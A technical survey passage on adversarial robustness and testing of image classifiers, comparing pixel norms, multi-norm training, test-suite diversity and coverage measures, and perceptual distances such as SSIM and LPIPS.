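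Robust training can also make the perturbations found under different norms more alike in direction. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) compared L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. In a network with ordinary training, the L1 and L∞ perturbations spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 possible directions. After L∞ training, all three kinds lay mostly within the same 250 directions, which Patil and colleagues attribute to a flatter boundary between the labels.

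Even when the directions are similar, a network can fail at a much smaller distance in one norm than in another. Patil and colleagues also found that networks trained with four L∞ methods reached only about 15% to 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they had to withstand L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on the same picture.

A tester can therefore use one norm as a rough filter when the networks were trained similarly and differ greatly in robustness. On CIFAR-10, L1 and L2 would give much the same ranking even for networks trained differently. L∞ results are not a safe substitute for results in the other three norms if only some of the networks were trained on L∞ attacks.

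### Training against several norms at once

If a single network were robust under every norm, the choice of norm would matter less. Researchers measure progress towards such a network with union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Union accuracy cannot exceed the network's accuracy under the hardest of these norms.

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, describe three ways to train for union accuracy. Training on whichever attack does the most damage to each picture gives good union accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Averaging over the attacks reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures less but gives lower union accuracy. Picking one attack at random takes less computation, and it gives slightly better union accuracy than averaging.

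Jiang and Singh's method takes the pictures that a network gets right under one attack, usually L∞, and trains the network to give similar outputs for them under another, usually L1. It also adds useful parts of ordinary training. They reached a union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet by retraining networks that were already robust.

They chose L1 and L∞ as the main pair because they thought these had the largest norm balls by volume. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the L1 ball has a smaller volume than the L2 and L∞ balls. The pair is still a sensible choice, because a linear classifier that is robust in the L1 and L∞ balls is also robust within the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

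This no longer works if the L2 radius is much larger. *S2O* (2026) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. S2O itself adds a penalty during training that reduces the correlation between the network's weights, and the results here combine it with Jiang and Singh's method:

| Training method | Radii for L∞, L2 and L1 | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
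| Tramèr and Boneh | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| *S2O* | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Croce and Hein | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| *S2O* | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

L1 is the hardest norm at the first set of radii and L2 is the hardest at the second, so which norm appears to be the weak point of these networks depends partly on the radii. Croce and Hein's method does badly at an L2 radius of 1.5, which is unsurprising because it trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks.

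In *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026), Zhang and Wang tried to avoid the compromise by giving one network several "experts", alternative versions of some of its layers, and a router that assigns each picture to an expert. They made the experts by training one network on L1 attacks and another on L∞ attacks, then looking for good intermediate networks on a curve between the two sets of weights. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 15.9%, the best of the earlier methods they tested, to 18.2%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it rose from 37.5% to 39.7%. L∞ was the hardest norm on both datasets.

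The router creates a new weakness. Zhang and Wang designed an L∞ attack that steers a picture towards the L1 expert and then makes that expert fail. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.6% under this attack and 19.7% under AutoAttack's L∞ attacks. If both attacks used the same radius, the true L∞ accuracy and the union accuracy are at most 14.6%. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under AutoAttack's L∞ attacks but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under their own attack, so testing with AutoAttack alone would have made the more vulnerable network look better.

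Adding one kind of attack to training can also reduce robustness to other kinds. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started with an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, briefly retrained it on each of 21 attacks in turn, and measured the effect on its robustness to the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change meaningful properties of a picture, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones.

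Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, radii and definitions of "union". *Generalist++* (2025) defines union as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2. By that definition, C8 would score 49% at the usual radii, although it withstands L∞ attacks on only 35.7% of pictures.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The rankings by Scionis and colleagues depend on which networks they included. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 12 were trained on L∞ attacks, four on L2, two on L0, one on L1, and one on three norms together. C8 is the benchmark's only network trained on L1 alone, so its results may reflect its particular training method as much as the norm.

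C14 comes last under every norm and has a robust accuracy of 0% at all three usual radii. Patil and colleagues explain that the method behind it aims to detect altered pictures from the network's low confidence, not to classify them correctly. C14's low score therefore does not show whether the detection works.

All the attacks in the pool are white-box attacks, which use the network's internal gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks cannot properly test a defence that hides its gradients or includes steps without gradients. A network with such a defence could appear more robust than it is, perhaps by a larger margin under some norms than others. Adding attacks that use only the network's outputs would help.

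The L0 results are also less settled than the others. When the budget rose from 4,000 to 8,000 queries, C15, one of the two L0-trained networks, fell from third to fourth place under L0. The benchmark has no AutoAttack result for L0 to check these scores against.

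## Whether distance within a test suite predicts the faults it finds

Two test suites can have the same number of pictures, all within the same distance of their seeds, and still differ greatly in variety. If a tester makes 100 tests from one seed with an L∞ radius of 8/255, the triangle inequality means that no two tests can differ by more than 16/255 in any pixel value. If the tester instead makes one test from each of 100 seeds, the tests will differ about as much as the seeds do. Some testers therefore also use distance to measure a suite's variety, hoping that a more varied suite will find more faults.

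### Failures and faults

A failure is an input that the network gets wrong, and a fault is a problem in the network that causes failures. Suppose suite A has 1,000 tests and the network fails on 100 of them, all pictures of white lorries against a bright sky that it labels as ships. Suite B also has 1,000 tests, and the network fails on only 20, of which five are the same white lorry problem and the other 15 come from four other faults. A has five times as many failures as B but reveals only one fault, while B reveals five. Retraining the network on more white lorries may remove all of A's failures, but 15 of B's will remain.

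In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace failures to a faulty line of code. A neural network has no such line, so researchers have to estimate how many faults cause its failures. Sun and colleagues' percentages for DeepConcolic are based on failures rather than faults, so the higher percentage for one norm may come from tests that exposed the same fault many times.

### Variety measured in image features

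*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) examines whether more varied test suites expose more faults. It uses unaltered pictures from four standard collections, so no norm limits the tests. Each picture is described by 512 features, which are numbers that the VGG-16 network computes from it, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The features reflect things like shapes and colours, so two photographs of similar objects can have similar features even if they differ greatly pixel by pixel.

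Their main measure was geometric diversity. If V is a table with one row of features for each picture, then

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where det is the determinant, which here equals the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in more similar directions, it is 0.36, and for two identical rows it is 0. The measure uses Euclidean geometry, like L2, but it is not purely a distance, because doubling every feature of two pictures multiplies their score by 16.

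Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, which uses a norm to combine the standard deviations of the features across the suite. With the L2 norm, this gives the typical distance of a picture from the suite's average. The measure can mislead, since two tight groups far apart may score higher than a suite whose pictures all differ. A third measure, based on file compression, did not rise when they added more classes of picture to a suite, so they dropped it.

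To estimate the faults, they took every picture that a network got wrong and added the correct label and the wrong label to its 512 features. They compressed these lists with the UMAP algorithm and grouped them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters and sets isolated points aside. They counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

They checked this estimate by retraining two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its pictures to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. The two networks had got all of these pictures wrong, and after retraining they got an average of 67% and 69% right. On the other clusters, the averages were 28% and 30%. The gap suggests that failures in the same cluster tend to share a cause, although retraining also corrected more than a quarter of the failures in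 other clusters, which were supposedly unrelated.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, for six combinations of network and picture collection. This gave 30 correlations with the number of faults for each measure:

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 of 30 |
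| Seven coverage criteria together | 18 of 210 |

Chance alone would produce about five positive results among the 210 for coverage, so coverage did slightly better than chance but was not a reliable predictor.

The correlations for geometric diversity are consistent but small. An earlier version of the paper, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), gives values between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the six combinations. At the average of 0.31, diversity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how the suites rank by faults.

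These values are also surprisingly uniform. If the true correlation is 0.31, the correlation measured on 60 suites should vary by about 0.12 from one sample to the next, and about a third of the results should not be statistically significant. The 20 values vary by only about 0.04, and all 30 results are significant. A replication with new samples would show whether the relationship is this steady.

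The same VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and the clusters, so a suite that is spread out in these features might reach more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering all the test pictures, including those the networks got right. Suites that covered more of these general clusters did not contain more faults, which eases this concern. A stronger check would define the faults with a different feature network.

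In preliminary experiments, they found no significant correlation between diversity and the plain failure rate. This is hard to explain for small suites. One of their CIFAR-10 networks fails on 17% of the test pictures, so a suite of 100 contains about 17 failures. If the 187 clusters were equal in size, those failures would fall into about 16 different clusters. The number of faults would then be almost the same as the number of failures, so diversity should predict both or neither. Very uneven cluster sizes could explain the result.

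### Searching for failures directly

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that because the goal of testing a classifier is to find inputs it gets wrong, the search should target those inputs directly rather than aim for variety. They call this directed testing, by analogy with software tools that look for one particular kind of bug.

The experiments changed each test picture in many ways, used a score to choose the most promising version, and repeated this for five rounds. Directed scores estimate how close the network is to a wrong answer, while diversity scores favour pictures that produce different or unusual activity in the network. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 after these rounds, which was 92.3% at the start. Small distortions are changes within an L2 or L∞ limit, and natural changes include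 rotation, blur and zoom.

| Score | Type | Small distortions | Natural changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss predicted from the gradient | Directed | 6.1% | 35.4% |
| Loss measured by running the network | Directed | 87.3% | 0.2% |
| Difference in the network's outputs | Diversity | 91.9% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive test selection | Diversity | 91.2% | 18.0% |
| Neuron coverage | Diversity | 92.2% | 23.5% |

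For small distortions, the gradient method had an unfair advantage over the diversity scores because it calculated its distortion directly, while the other methods selected from 140 random ones. The other directed score is a fairer comparison because it selected from the same kind of random distortions, and it led the diversity scores by only four to five percentage points.

Part of the directed scores' advantage also follows from how they are defined. Wang and colleagues used another directed score, the margin score, which is the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct label. It is positive exactly when the network gets the picture wrong. A tester who runs the network on every version and picks the one with the highest margin will therefore find a failure in that round whenever one exists, and no diversity score can do better when choosing from the same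 versions.

These results do not contradict those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, because the two groups counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted how many seeds led to a failure, not how many causes those failures had, and they did not test geometric diversity. They accept that variety matters for other goals, such as checking whether a network works worse for some groups of people. A tester could combine the two approaches by choosing varied seeds and running a directed search from each.

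Wang and colleagues pooled L2 and L∞ distortions, so their results cannot show which norm finds more failures. Their radii probably led the search to use mostly L∞ distortions. On CIFAR-10, each round allowed an L2 change of 0.03 or an L∞ change of 0.006. To a first approximation, the L2 step changes the network's loss by 0.03 times the gradient's L2 norm, and the L∞ step changes it by 0.006 times the gradient's L1 norm. The L∞ step is therefore stronger when the L1 norm is more than five times the L2 norm, as it is for any gradient spread evenly over more than 25 of the 3,072 input values. If the search took the stronger step each time, it would almost always have taken the L∞ step.

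### What happens when a tool tries to raise coverage

A coverage criterion could be a useful target for generating tests even if it doesn't predict faults in random suites. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using 2,095 suites of 100 pictures each. They modified two attacks by adding a term that rewards even activity across a layer of neurons. This makes inactive neurons fire, which raises neuron coverage.

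Giving this term more weight reduced the attacks' average success rate from 65% to as little as 35%. The drop is partly due to the search now having two goals, so it does not prove that high coverage itself makes a suite worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues also correlated coverage with the success rate for eight networks, two attacks and four definitions of an active neuron. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. The 0.7 threshold is demanding, and no published correlation for geometric diversity reaches it.

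The paper's correlations vary too much between networks to support its general conclusion that raising coverage leads to fewer defects. For ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6, but for most combinations of attack and definition, the average correlation over all the networks was close to zero.

The pictures also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. Harel-Canada and colleagues found this pattern in 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and two automatic measures of realism, which came from research on image generators. One of the attacks used L∞ radii of 0.1 to 0.3. For CIFAR-10 pictures, this is three to ten times the usual 8/255, so some loss of realism was likely even without the coverage term.

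One experiment shows how a tool can raise coverage while making a suite less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 pictures of each handwritten digit and altered them to increase coverage, which rose by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered pictures as 8. Pictures of an 8 activate more neurons than those of most other digits, so pushing pictures towards an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

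All these experiments used L∞, which Harel-Canada and colleagues chose because L∞ attacks are efficient and can produce natural pictures. The experiments therefore cannot show whether coverage would be a better target under L0, L1 or L2.

### Coverage from invalid inputs

An input can add to coverage even if it is useless as a test. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often this happens with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns what its training pictures look like and estimates how probable a new picture is. They counted a picture as invalid if this estimate fell below a threshold. For handwritten digits, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothes.

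By this standard, 42% of the generated tests were invalid on average. The share varied widely even within one tool. When DeepXplore altered a rectangle in a handwritten digit, more than 90% of the results were invalid, but when it added tiny black patches, fewer than 1% were.

When Dola and colleagues ran DeepConcolic, every test it generated was invalid. They used global optimisation, its solver for L0, and started from a single seed. They did not run it with L∞, so the invalid tests could be due to L0's scattered pixel changes, the solver or the seed.

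A picture is invalid in this sense if it looks unlike the training data, but its original label may still be correct, as with a smudged 7. The autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the four digit networks. Yet Guo and colleagues had inspected DLFuzz's failures and found no picture that had turned into something else.

Dola and colleagues then compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests on eight networks, using four coverage criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests necessarily reached at least as much coverage. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 59% (27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz). A tester therefore cannot tell from a rise in coverage whether the new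 tests are realistic.

They also changed DeepXplore so that it searched for probable pictures as well as disagreements between networks. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for photographs of house numbers. But the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, so a separate validity check might show a smaller improvement.

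### Why FGSM inputs are not enough

Researchers often test a coverage criterion by adding adversarial examples to a suite and checking whether coverage rises. Chen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020) that adding any pictures can raise it. In one trial, 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave 58.5% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%.

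They therefore kept the size of the suites constant and varied the share of adversarial examples. For each network, attack and size, they made 500 suites and correlated coverage with that share. The results for boundary coverage, which looks for neuron values outside the range seen in training, depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Norm | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
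| FGSM | L∞ | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| BIM, an iterative version of FGSM | L∞ | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | L2 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| JSMA | L0 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, boundary coverage detects adversarial examples from FGSM fairly well but shows no useful relationship with those from the other three attacks, so a researcher who used only FGSM would overestimate how well it works. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM does not minimize the size of its changes, so its images tend to be further from the originals and push neurons to more extreme values. They conclude that researchers should evaluate testing methods on several attacks and on harder image datasets than MNIST and CIFAR-10.

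The main difference among the results in the table is not explained by which of the three norms an attack uses. FGSM and BIM both use L∞, yet BIM's results are closer to those of the L0 and L2 attacks than to FGSM's. The CIFAR-100 column is better evidence for this than the CIFAR-10 column, where BIM and Carlini and Wagner's attack gave almost identical correlations for all seven coverage criteria. This is surprising for two such different attacks and could be due to a mistake in the data.

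When the suites contained only ordinary pictures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation of 0.4 or more between any coverage criterion and the share of failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also got poor results for coverage, although they counted clusters of failures rather than individual failures.

None of these five studies changed the norm while keeping the rest of the search the same, so they cannot show whether one norm finds more distinct faults than another. A tester could pool the failures from every norm, cluster them and count how many clusters each norm reached. But L0 failures often have scattered dots and L∞ failures often have a faint tint. If the image features used for clustering pick up this difference, two failures with the same cause could end up in separate clusters. The tester could check for this by retraining the network on the L0 failures. If that also corrects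 the L∞ failures, the two groups probably share a fault.

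## What people judge to be a small change

Researchers usually defend a norm limit by saying that people cannot see the changes it allows. This defence dates back at least to the paper that introduced FGSM, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which noted that some early adversarial photographs looked identical to the originals. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed how 32 later papers justified their norms. Of these papers, 27 used a pixel norm. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

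A norm is not a good stand-in for perception, because its limit can allow changes that look large and exclude changes that look small.

### Counterexamples in both directions

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white stroke on a black background, 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 others from black to white. The change has an L0 size of 40, an L1 size of 40, an L2 size of 6.3 and an L∞ size of 1. The L1, L2 and L∞ sizes are each at least three times the radius that Tramèr and Boneh used for that norm on MNIST, but few people would notice the move.

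The numbers are larger for photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) slightly shifted and rotated two CIFAR-10 pictures, of a dog and a horse. The animals were still easy to recognise, but at least 3,010 of each picture's 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 size of the change was at least 15.8, over 30 times the usual radius.

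For the opposite case, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible until both people and a network would misread them. This took 35 pixels on average, which is fewer than the number that change when the stroke moves by one pixel.

Sharif and colleagues then asked 399 people to label pictures, with a separate study for each norm. Each person saw either unaltered pictures, pictures from an attack that targeted only the network, or pictures designed to mislead people as well. The percentages of correct labels were:

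| Norm and size of change | Pictures | Unaltered | Attack on the network | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The changes in the last two columns are similar in size but have very different results, so size alone cannot show whether people will still give a picture its original label.

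The L2 and L∞ results depend on generous limits. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published one, and they accept that smaller limits might not allow pictures that mislead people. The L0 result is more worrying for testers, since Sun and colleagues let DeepConcolic change up to 100 pixels of an MNIST digit. The three rows are not a ranking of the norms, because the pictures, the limits and the methods of making misleading pictures all differed.

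### One test for every pixel norm

Sen and colleagues asked when a change first becomes visible, a threshold psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants started from the original and pressed one arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, or another to weaken it, as far back as the original. They submitted the picture as soon as it looked different.

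Each photograph was changed in ten different ways. Two of the changes came from attacks, and the other eight moved a chosen set of values by the same amount. The sets ranged from one colour value in one pixel to every value in the picture. Four extra trials checked whether participants were paying attention by making the picture suddenly very noisy at step 20. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all four.

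The experiment could test every value of p at once. Suppose that for some p, people notice a change exactly when its Lp size passes a threshold, which may differ between photographs. If a change moves s values by an amount a each, its size is

‖δ‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p)

Two changes with the same s and a therefore have the same size for every p. If any pixel norm matched perception, people would notice both at the same strength.

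Participants did not notice the two changes to the cat picture equally early. One change altered the red values of 288 scattered pixels, and the other altered 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the one around the eyes at 37. If people noticed both equally early, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. The location of a change affects how soon people notice it, and no pixel norm takes location into account.

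Colour and edges matter too. The table gives the median strength at which people noticed four changes to the panda, and the size of each change at that strength:

| Change | Strength | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| All three values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| All values in a central square | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
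| All values in the picture | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

A perfect norm would give 1 in the last row. People noticed the change to the square earlier than the change to the whole picture, although the square contains only about a ninth of the values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white panda. L0 fails for a simpler reason, which is that the number of changed values stays the same while the change goes from invisible to obvious.

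They also looked for the best approximation by calculating, for each measure, the standard deviation of the just-noticeable pictures' sizes divided by the size of the original photograph. This was smallest at p = 3. Dividing by the photograph's size is questionable, because that size also depends on p. The table allows a rough check without this division, and L3 again does better than L1, L2 and L∞. At p = 4 the largest size would be 3.0 times the smallest, so these four changes do not show that 3 is the best value.

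A tester could build an L3 attack easily. For a linear score, the best L3 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to the square root of its gradient entry's magnitude, which spreads the change more evenly than L2 does. Duhme and colleagues instead preferred exponents below 2, from 1.3 to 1.5, for sparsity and smoothness. Three photographs are too few to establish 3 as a general rule.

### People's ratings of real attacks

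Most of the changes that Sen and colleagues used were artificial. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered pictures. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each one beside its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen existing measures of image quality. The rank correlations, ignoring their signs, included:

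| Measure | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that norms are unsuitable and that the quality measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this conclusion for L∞, which came last, but not for L2, because only MAD ranked the pictures better. L2 and PSNR tie because PSNR is calculated from the average squared change, so for pictures of equal size it always gives the same order as L2, reversed. PSNR had a higher linear correlation (0.962 against 0.914), but the two measures contain the same information, so the difference reflects how well a fitted curve matched each one.

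L2 probably did well here because the six attacks mostly add noise-like patterns, and a stronger pattern of the same sort is both larger in L2 and easier to see. It probably did badly on the panda because those changes differed in shape, colour and position. L2 is therefore a fair guide to visibility for a tester who uses only noise-like attacks, but not for comparing noise with a patch or a tint. None of the 360 pictures came from JSMA, so L0's score may not apply to attacks that change only a few pixels.

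### How SSIM works

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used human judgement in place of L1 to guide an evolutionary search for altered traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures. People have to keep giving judgements while such a search runs, so an automatic tool needs a formula instead, and researchers have borrowed several from image processing.

SSIM compares small patches at the same position in two pictures and averages the results. If the patches have mean brightnesses μₓ and μᵧ, standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, and covariance σₓᵧ, then

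SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

Identical patches score 1. The first factor falls when the patches differ in average brightness, and the second falls when they differ in contrast or their light and dark areas no longer line up. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

For example, a tester could brighten every pixel of a patch by 0.05, or move each pixel up or down by 0.05 at random. The two changes are the same size in all four norms. If the patch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, as a textured surface might, SSIM is 0.995 after the brightening and about 0.97 after the random change. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, as on a plain wall, SSIM is still 0.995 after the brightening but about 0.70 after the random change. Noise therefore lowers SSIM more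 than brightening does, and lowers it much more on a smooth surface than on a textured one.

Hameed and György (2021) used SSIM instead of a norm to limit an attack in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, so they set a separate minimum for each of its two factors and added a penalty when either fell below its minimum. Two altered versions of a handwritten 3 had almost the same L1 size (10.95 and 10.88), L2 size (2.69 and 2.67) and L∞ size (1.0 and 0.99). The first, from the elastic-net attack, was almost unrecognisable and had an SSIM of 0.39. The second, which their method made by improving the first, was easy to read and had an SSIM of 0.58. Both lie outside the usual MNIST radii, so a tester who kept to those radii would have rejected the readable version too.

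A tester who uses SSIM still has to choose how low a score to allow. Hameed and György judged by eye that CIFAR-10 pictures stay recognisable at an SSIM of about 0.7, but they could still see changes at 0.95. SSIM can also be low for images that look alike and high for images that look different. Sharif and colleagues found that the slightly moved horse scored only 0.36 against its original. A portrait scored 0.95 against a copy with another person's face, but only 0.87 against a copy of the same face with added noise.

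### LPIPS as a limit on perturbations

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each picture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations (the neurons' outputs) at each layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the activations to an L2 length of 1.
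3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long list for each picture, and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

LPIPS still uses a norm, but applies it to the network's features instead of pixels. The original version also gives the features weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights.

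Their neural perceptual threat model allows any change with an LPIPS distance of at most ε. The permitted region has no simple shape, so ordinary attacks cannot easily stay inside it. Their strongest attack maximises

(highest score for a wrong label − score for the right label) − λ × (LPIPS distance beyond ε)

and adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty, until the altered picture stays within the limit.

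One study tested how well distance measures match human judgment, using 2,800 pairs of pictures. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each. LPIPS, calculated with an older network, AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better than L2. These correlations compare averages for each attack, so LPIPS could still be wrong about many individual pairs.

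The experiment also gave Laidlaw and colleagues a way to match radii. They chose limits at which people noticed the different attacks about equally often, then measured accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The five attacks in the last column are L∞, L2, a bending of the picture, a recolouring, and a change to the data in its JPEG file:

| Attacks used in training | Unaltered pictures | L∞ | L2 | All five attacks |
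|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 12.3% |
| Limited by LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 32.5% |

Training against LPIPS-limited attacks gave by far the best protection against the five attacks together, although that training included none of them. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures more than training against L∞ or L2 attacks did.

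The L∞ and L2 columns are better evidence for ranking two norms than most of the evidence so far, because human judgement set the radii. L2 attacks did more damage than L∞ attacks on eight of the nine networks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, and on the ninth both reduced accuracy to zero. This favours L2 over L∞ for a tester who wants as many failures as possible at a given level of visibility. But the advantage was only about five points on the L2-trained network, and the attacks were only roughly matched in visibility. The comparison also used a single picture collection and left out L0 and L1.

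### Fooling a perceptual distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and small changes can mislead neural networks. Sen and colleagues had already seen a sign of this with deep features. Among just-noticeable changes to the macaw image, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for changes made by an attack. This was a harsh test, because the features came from Inception V3, the network the attack was designed to fool.

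Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, attacked the distances deliberately. They took 12,227 sets of three pictures in which all the human judges agreed about which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference. They then altered the closer picture very slightly, trying to make the distance rank it as the further one. The last two columns count only the sets that the measure had ranked correctly beforehand:

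| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by small changes to many pixels | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often but was also the easiest to mislead. DISTS, a learned distance designed to tolerate small differences in texture, also agreed closely with people but was not weak against changes spread over many pixels. Changing a single pixel, however, still reversed two thirds of its rankings. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible, but did not ask people to judge the images again.

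These attacks gave similar pictures a large distance. In a testing tool, that mistake would discard valid tests. The opposite mistake, giving an obvious change a small distance, is worse for a tester because it would let in pictures whose original label may no longer be right. An attack that searches within an LPIPS limit could exploit such mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues included pictures from their own LPIPS-limited attacks in the human study, which is some evidence that these mistakes were not common at the limits they used.

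### Making the distance robust

One remedy is to retrain the distance on pictures altered by attacks, as Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) did with the weights of LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, they could push the ordinary LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level they considered visible, for nearly all the ImageNet-100 pictures they tried. The retrained distance stayed well below 0.5 on the same altered pictures.

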